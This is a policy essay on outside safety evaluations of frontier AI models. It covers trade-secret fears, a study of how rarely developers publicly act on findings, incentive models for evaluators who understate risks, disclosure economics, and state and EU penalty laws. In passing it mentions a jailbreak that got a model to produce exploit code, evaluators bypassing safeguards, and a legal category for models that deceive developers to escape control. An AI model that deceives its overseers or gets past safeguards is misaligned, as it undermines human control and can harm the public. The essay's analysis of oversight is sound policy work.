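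Developers worry that evaluators will carry away trade secrets. An evaluator working on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or learn how engineers solve a problem, and the developer cannot redact what the evaluator remembers. Charnock and colleagues suggest company laptops, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With a waiting period, an evaluator could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

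Lawsuits are harder to guard against. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a developer might reasonably fear that an evaluator's unpublished notes will end up in court too. An agreement can require the evaluator to warn the developer of a legal demand and to ask the court for confidentiality, but it can't override a court order. If assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them.

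California's case against OpenAI gives developers reasons both to disclose and to keep quiet. Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure of problems with monitoring its internal agents, so the company gave the state material by being candid. But in the complaint he also criticizes the gap between the 27 incidents OpenAI made public and the 80 or more it acknowledged to investigators. The two totals may use different definitions of an incident, and no court has ruled on the claim. If the state wins on this point, partial disclosure will look riskier than full disclosure, much as auditors fear lawsuits over warnings they did not give.

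Mandatory assessments would remove the disadvantage for volunteers. Illinois has passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. These audits are narrower than the open-ended investigation Cotra wants, but developers can't opt out of them.

### How often developers publicly respond

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, tries to find out what happens after outsiders publish a finding. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports dated March 2023 to August 2026 from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. They counted 1,120 distinct findings, then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had acted on them.

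Most of the findings were not warnings that anyone could follow up. The researchers kept 211 that were adverse, were based on tests or other data, and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each finding also had to point to something that could be a credible hazard under the safety frameworks that developers publish. This last requirement is sensible because a company can't complain that it was judged by standards it never accepted.

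Of these findings, 179 met the criteria the researchers had set in advance for significant risk. They then checked whether the company had responded with a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A measure counted only if it was proportionate to the problem and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found such a response for 25 findings and none for the other 154, or 86 percent of the total.

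The study documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19 percent, but binding action in only one case. The American order against Fable 5 shows how forceful binding action can be, although it followed a report from Amazon, which is not the kind of organisation the study covered.

The 86 percent figure may include serious findings that developers acted on. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without mentioning who found the problem. It may have discovered the flaw in its own tests and already started work. Some fixes appear only in the next model, where nobody connects them to an old report. The latest findings in the sample were only about three months old when the study came out, which left little time for a company to respond and for the researchers to notice.

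Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic fixed a bug in its monitoring less than 24 hours after METR found it during a visit in March. The public knows this because METR wrote about it. If Anthropic had not also described the fix and credited METR, the finding would count as lacking a documented response under the Belfer Center's definition, despite the quick fix.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what happens out of sight. If companies quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that had no documented response, the true response rate would be:

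(25 + 0.5 × 154) ÷ 179 = 102 ÷ 179 = 57%

If they quietly dealt with none, the figure would be 14 percent. The study can't show which figure is closer, and its conclusion is limited to what the public evidence supports. A company's public credit to an evaluator doesn't prove that the evaluator caused the change either, because the company might have made the same change a month later anyway.

Still, without a record, people outside the company cannot tell a silent fix from no fix, and other developers cannot learn from any fix. Both works favour formal duties to respond, which is unsurprising because Casper also helped write the paper recommending embedded assessments. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends similar arrangements for access, response, repair, checking and follow-up.

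Evaluators would learn more by repeating their original tests than by searching for announcements. An evaluator that had found a way past a model's safeguards could try it again three months later, whether or not the developer had published anything. To learn whether the warning caused the repair, evaluators would also need some comparable flaws that they had not yet reported. Withholding serious flaws for an experiment would be wrong, but evaluators could report some minor ones immediately, delay reporting others by a few weeks, and compare how many in each group disappeared in the meantime.

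### Disclosures that change little

The Belfer Center's figures suggest that many AI findings neither increase nor reduce the danger they describe. Specialists read the report, the developer thanks the evaluator or disputes the severity, and the model stays on sale in much the same form. Much of the argument about warnings assumes instead that somebody will react, either by making the danger worse or by reducing it.

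The study supports only half of that picture, because it looked for responses that reduce danger and did not count rivals who sped up or criminals who learned something. Those effects probably vary widely too, and many of the 1,120 findings would have been of little use to either group. Even the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which attracted far more attention than an ordinary evaluation, seems to have done little to speed up OpenAI that spring. Most published findings probably leave the risk of a catastrophe almost unchanged.

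Disclosures can have a large average effect even if most of them change nothing. Suppose that 98 of 100 disclosures change nothing, one leads to a repair that prevents a major attack, and one gives an attacker a crucial idea. The case for publishing then depends entirely on the last two. Evaluators may be unable to tell in advance which kind of disclosure they are making, and counting documented responses gives a trivial patch the same weight as a vital one.

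An auditor's going-concern opinion that puts a borrower in default forces its lenders to respond, even if only by signing a waiver. An AI evaluator's finding usually has no such automatic consequence. Charnock and colleagues want a named senior employee to be accountable for each set of findings, and the developer to publish which recommendations it will adopt, by when, and why it rejects the rest. Serious disputes would go to the board and, in extreme cases, eventually to a government. These rules would make findings harder to ignore, but would also give developers more reason to dispute their wording before publication.

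## When evaluators can be expected to understate a finding

An evaluator has a reason to understate a danger whenever reporting it would hurt the evaluator more than silence is likely to, even if a candid report would make everyone safer. AI evaluators probably face this problem more often than auditors, because few people can check their work and, outside Europe, the fines for silence are small. But an alarming finding can also be good for business, which gives evaluators a reason to overstate it.

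### The public's interest and the evaluator's

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator finds that a new AI model could help attackers cause a disaster. If nobody else learns of this, the chance of a disaster over the next year is 10 percent. Publishing the finding would let software makers and officials prepare, which would lower that chance by four percentage points. Publishing would also encourage rival developers and give criminals ideas, which would raise it by one point.

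danger after publication = 10% − 4 + 1 = 7%

Publication lowers the danger by three points, so the public would want the evaluator to publish. But publishing would cost the evaluator $100,000 in lost business. Staying silent would cost it $200,000 in fines and lost reputation if anyone found out, and there is a 20 percent chance of that:

expected cost of silence = 20% × $200,000 = $40,000

The evaluator saves $60,000 by understating the danger. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, a difference of three percentage points in its probability is worth $30 million to the public, but that amount doesn't affect the evaluator's finances.

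Publishing becomes the better choice for the evaluator once the chance of discovery passes 50 percent, which is the cost of publishing divided by the cost of being found out. At 60 percent, for example, silence costs $120,000. Conscience can also change the choice, since an evaluator who would pay more than $20,000 to lower the danger by one point will publish even at the original 20 percent. Many evaluators surely care that much, so the example shows the pressure on evaluators but doesn't predict what any particular one will do.

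If the evaluator's silence would come to light only through a disaster, the chance of discovery is at most the chance of the disaster, which is 10 percent here. The expected cost of silence is then at most $20,000. The chance of discovery can reach 50 percent only if somebody is able to expose the evaluator before a disaster happens.

Colleagues are the most likely people to do that. At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full text of its Risk Reports. Suppose that each of 200 readers has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing a misleading report, independently of the others:

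chance that at least one speaks out = 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ = 63%

With 20 readers, the chance that someone speaks up is only about 10 percent. Colleagues are not independent, because they share an employer and may own its shares, so even 200 readers could all stay quiet for the same reason. Still, showing a report to many employees is easy for a developer and makes understating a finding much riskier.

An evaluator can also publish a softened report. Suppose a vague one costs $30,000 in lost business. Vagueness is hard to prove, so there is only a 10 percent chance of the $200,000 penalty:

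expected cost of a vague report = $30,000 + 10% × $200,000 = $50,000

If an evaluator who stays silent has a 20 percent chance of being caught, silence is still the cheapest option, at $40,000. If the chance is 60 percent, a vague report is cheapest, since a candid one costs $100,000 and silence costs $120,000. Catching more of the evaluators who publish nothing may therefore only lead them to publish vague reports, unless someone can also compare the wording with the evidence. Narrow testing is even harder to catch, because an evaluator who never looked for a danger can truthfully deny having found it.

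### When publication would do harm

Now suppose that races and leaks add five points instead of one, as they might if rival developers are nearly level:

danger after publication = 10% − 4 + 5 = 11%

Publishing now makes a disaster slightly more likely than silence would, so a heavy penalty for not publishing would backfire by pushing the evaluator to increase that risk.

A confidential report to the government might still help. Officials could warn the makers of the most important software without telling everyone else. Suppose this achieves three of the four points of protection and the few leaks add half a point:

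danger after a confidential report = 10% − 3 + 0.5 = 7.5%

A confidential report may also cost the evaluator less, because customers do not hear of it. If reporting costs $50,000, a 25 percent chance of discovery is enough to make it worthwhile. Society could then get most of the benefit with a much weaker threat.

These figures depend on how officials behave. In June 2026, a private warning to the American government led to the removal of Anthropic's two newest models from the market, a far more severe consequence than most published findings have had. A government might also respond to news of a powerful model by telling its own country's developers to speed up. Outsiders can't tell if officials do nothing.

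An evaluator who would lose money by publishing a finding will tend to be persuaded by the argument that publishing could set off a race. That argument may be right, so outsiders cannot dismiss it just because it is convenient, but they can ask whether the evaluator told the government. An evaluator who sincerely fears a race has a good reason to keep a finding from the public but usually a much weaker reason to keep it from officials. Withholding it from both needs a further explanation, such as evidence that officials leak or overreact.

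### What readers can infer from silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that staying silent can completely fail to hide a company's bad news. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), this result holds when disclosure costs nothing, the company can prove what it discloses, and everyone knows that the company has the information.

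Suppose a safety test can rate a model's danger at 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 percent, all equally likely. Every developer has run the test, everyone knows it, and each developer wants to look as safe as possible. If they all stay silent, customers assume the average, 6 percent. Developers with results of 2 and 4 percent then gain by publishing. The average among the rest is now 8 percent, so the developer with 6 percent publishes too. That leaves an average of 9 percent, and the developer with 8 percent publishes. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves only the worst result unpublished, which everyone can then work out.

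Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why unravelling can stop. If readers are not sure that a developer ran the test, a silent developer might simply have nothing to report. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces this and several later results to the same cause, which is that a sender can't prove it has no evidence. The table applies Dye's idea to the same five results, assuming that an untested model is as dangerous as the average:

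| Readers' belief that a test took place | Results that developers hide | Danger that readers infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10% | 10% |
| 90% likely | 10% | 8.6% |
| 50% likely | 8% and 10% | 6.9% |

In the last row, a developer with the worst possible result looks only slightly more dangerous than average without lying, because readers think it may not have run the test.

People may also stay silent when everyone knows about the test but publishing harms the publisher, as Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia showed in the early 1980s. Suppose publishing exposes trade secrets, which hurts a developer as much as looking 2.5 percentage points more dangerous. A developer with an 8 percent result would then prefer to stay silent. Readers infer 9 percent from silence and can no longer tell the second-worst result from the worst.

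Developers usually run many tests, which makes it easier to hide unfavorable results. If a developer runs ten and publishes the six most reassuring, readers who know there were ten will suspect the worst of the other four, but others may think they have seen everything. If developers published a list of planned tests before running any, readers could count the missing results without learning any dangerous details.

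A company's reporting habits also matter. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) models a firm that can report either sparingly or candidly between its mandatory reports. Candid reporting means publishing bad news more often, which can lower the firm's value more than continued silence would. A developer that starts publishing regular risk reports faces a similar problem, because people will notice if it stops.

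Auditing avoids much of Dye's problem because the law requires many companies to have an audit, so they can't plausibly claim that nobody looked. Such a company can still publish no accounts, as many failing Dutch companies did, but that gives lenders good reason to be suspicious. By contrast, outsiders often don't know which tests an AI developer has run on an unreleased model, or even that the model exists.

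### Four kinds of evaluator

The next table compares the private side of the choice for auditors and the main kinds of AI evaluator.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who loses from a warning | Main penalty for silence | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company auditor | The company it audits | The company, and the auditor if the client leaves | Lawsuits by investors and lenders | Anyone, once the company fails |
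| Developer's own staff | The developer | The developer, and staff who own its shares | Fines on the developer | Colleagues, and outsiders whom the developer lets in |
| Paid outside evaluator | The developer | The developer, and the evaluator if it loses work or access | Lost reputation | The developer, and other evaluators with similar access |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The developer, and the institute if it relies on voluntary access | Political criticism | Legislators, other agencies and the developer |

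An auditor who stays silent mostly hurts lenders and investors, who read the accounts and can sue. If an AI evaluator understates a dangerous finding, the victims could be hospital patients harmed by an AI-assisted attack who have never heard of the evaluator. They would find it hard to show that a candid report would have saved them, and much harder to show that they had relied on the misleading one.

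On these incentives alone, a developer's own staff seem the most likely to understate a finding. They also have the best evidence, so it would be unwise to replace them with outsiders who know less. Paid outsiders are in much the same position as auditors, but they face weaker penalties and have fewer potential clients. An unpaid evaluator such as METR is freer to report what it finds, though it still needs access to the developer's next model.

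A government institute has the least to lose financially, but if it tests models by agreement with developers, it has to stay on good terms with them. Its government may also want the country's AI industry to succeed. An institute with a legal right to demand access has less reason to soften its findings to please developers.

In a laboratory experiment, Matsumura and colleagues found that people playing auditors held back self-fulfilling warnings. A version in which people play AI evaluators could vary the chance of discovery as well as the harm from publishing. It would show how strongly people respond to each, though the stakes would be small.

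Better access for outsiders would make understating easier to detect. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators any further information they ask for, or tell them the specific reason for refusing. They also list unannounced assessments as an option, which would make it harder for a developer to prepare a reassuring picture in advance.

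### Where the comparison with auditing fails

Unlike an auditor, a developer may profit from an alarming finding. In the invented example, suppose publishing the finding costs the evaluator $100,000 in lost business but brings in $150,000 from customers impressed by the model's abilities. The evaluator profits from publishing even if silence carries no penalty. It also has a reason to describe a 10 percent danger as 20 percent.

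Whether a developer is tempted to exaggerate or understate a finding probably depends on what was found. Skill at breaking into computers comes from skill at programming, which customers want, while a broken safeguard shows only that the developer failed at something. Developers are therefore likely to exaggerate abilities and understate safeguard failures. Anthropic's record in 2026 loosely fits this pattern. In April, it was too confident about how much better Claude Mythos Preview had become at finding software flaws. In June, its first statement on the Fable 5 jailbreak left out that the model had produced code for exploiting a software flaw. Two cases are weak evidence, and haste could explain the June omission.

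Exaggeration makes rivals distrust sound evidence, as in *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*. It also weakens unravelling, because readers can treat silence as bad news only if they know what the developer wants to hide. If some developers want to seem dangerous, a silent one might have either a dangerous model or a mediocre one.

AI disasters are also much rarer than bankruptcies, so events seldom confirm or refute a warning. Suppose an evaluator knows that the danger is 10 percent a year but reports 1 percent, and does this for five separate models in five successive years:

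chance that no disaster contradicts the reports = 0.9⁵ = 59%

An evaluator who reported a 1 percent risk each time the true risk was 10 percent would more likely than not see no harm occur in five years and so appear accurate, while an honest evaluator who reported 10 percent would look alarmist over the same period. Developers also replace their models within months, so many predictions about a particular model never get a proper test.

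Auditors have also had decades to learn what happens to colleagues who keep quiet. The main laws on silence about AI risks either began to apply in 2026 or will in 2027, so evaluators have had little chance to see how strictly they are enforced.

### What the laws penalise

| Place | Starting date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
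| Illinois | January 2027, with compulsory audits from 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| European Union | August 2026 for the power to fine developers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The three state laws are very similar. Their fines apply to developers that build the most compute-intensive models and that, together with affiliated companies, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Under California's penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be liable for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report a serious incident, or breaking its own safety framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The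 New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same failures, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adds a fine for skipping the audit.

All three states require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, by the time they release a new model. This makes silence easier to notice, which is a condition of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. Leaving out an alarming result could also make the summary misleading, which is a separate violation. The ban on misleading statements does not distinguish understatement from exaggeration, so it should cover both.

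The rules are weaker for models that a developer uses only internally. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from public-records requests. This is close to the confidential report in the invented example. Officials can act without starting a race, but the public can't tell whether a developer has found anything dangerous.

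A developer does not have to report a frightening test result quickly just because it is frightening, since the laws define a "critical safety incident" mostly as one in which harm has already happened. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If a developer found that an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon, none of those deadlines would apply. The developer might also leave the finding out of its summary on internal use if it saw no danger in how its own staff used the model. The state might then learn of the finding only when the developer released the model.

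New York and Illinois share California's exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects honest mistakes, which is fair, because evaluators who feared a fine for every error would publish less. But to win a case over a deliberately narrow test, an attorney general would probably need internal messages showing that the staff knew the test was too narrow.

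Both California and New York reduced the maximum fine during negotiations. California's fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly. New York had originally set limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and an amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For the largest developers, even the original amounts were small. Suppose that understating a finding saves a developer $75 million, and that the developer earns $47 billion a year, the rate at which Anthropic was earning in May 2026. A certain $1 million fine would still leave it $74 million better off. The European maximum is very different:

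maximum European fine = 3% × $47 billion = $1.41 billion

chance of the fine needed to deter = $75 million ÷ $1.41 billion = 5.3%

That comparison makes state penalties look weaker than they are, because one misleading report might contain several violations, and a public lawsuit does damage beyond the fine. In its separate case over the Hugging Face attack, California is asking a court to make OpenAI give up profits, which could be worth far more. The comparison also overstates Europe's penalties, because a regulator may rarely impose the maximum.

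Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests and order developers to reduce risks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says a developer can be fined for ignoring a request for information or answering it incompletely or misleadingly. The office can therefore check for an understated finding by testing the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account, but only if officials think to ask. The European Commission describes technical talks with developers as the office's "first tool of choice", so fines may be rare.

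All of these fines fall on the developer, but Illinois tries to keep the required auditor honest in other ways. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the results. The auditor also sees the unredacted versions of what the developer published. Because the audit covers the section of the law that bans misleading statements, a good auditor should check whether the public summaries match the evidence.

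The Illinois law sets no fine for an auditor who is too lenient with a developer. It also lets the developer hire a different auditor every year. Belgian companies, which had to keep their auditors for three years, were much more likely to replace them after a going-concern opinion in the final year. An auditor in Illinois would face the threat of replacement every year. DLA Piper (2026) describes a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit AI developers. The risk of losing its licence would give an auditor more reason not to stay silent.

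Employees are more likely to expose a misleading report if the law protects them. Illinois forbids developers from punishing employees who warn officials, or certain colleagues, about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This covers employees responsible for assessing or managing serious incidents, though the state's general whistleblower law can protect others. California has similar protections, but its legislators removed contractors from them. According to DLA Piper, New York's law has no whistleblower protections. Contractors and outside evaluators often see the evidence that would expose a misleading report, so these gaps probably reduce the chance of discovery by more than a larger fine could offset.

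Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that American senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty of care could make it riskier to stay silent, because a developer that hid a known danger would find it hard to claim it had been careful. But the power to block a model would also make disclosure riskier. Developers would have less reason to hide a finding if officials could block only the dangerous uses, or lift the block quickly once the developer had fixed the problem.
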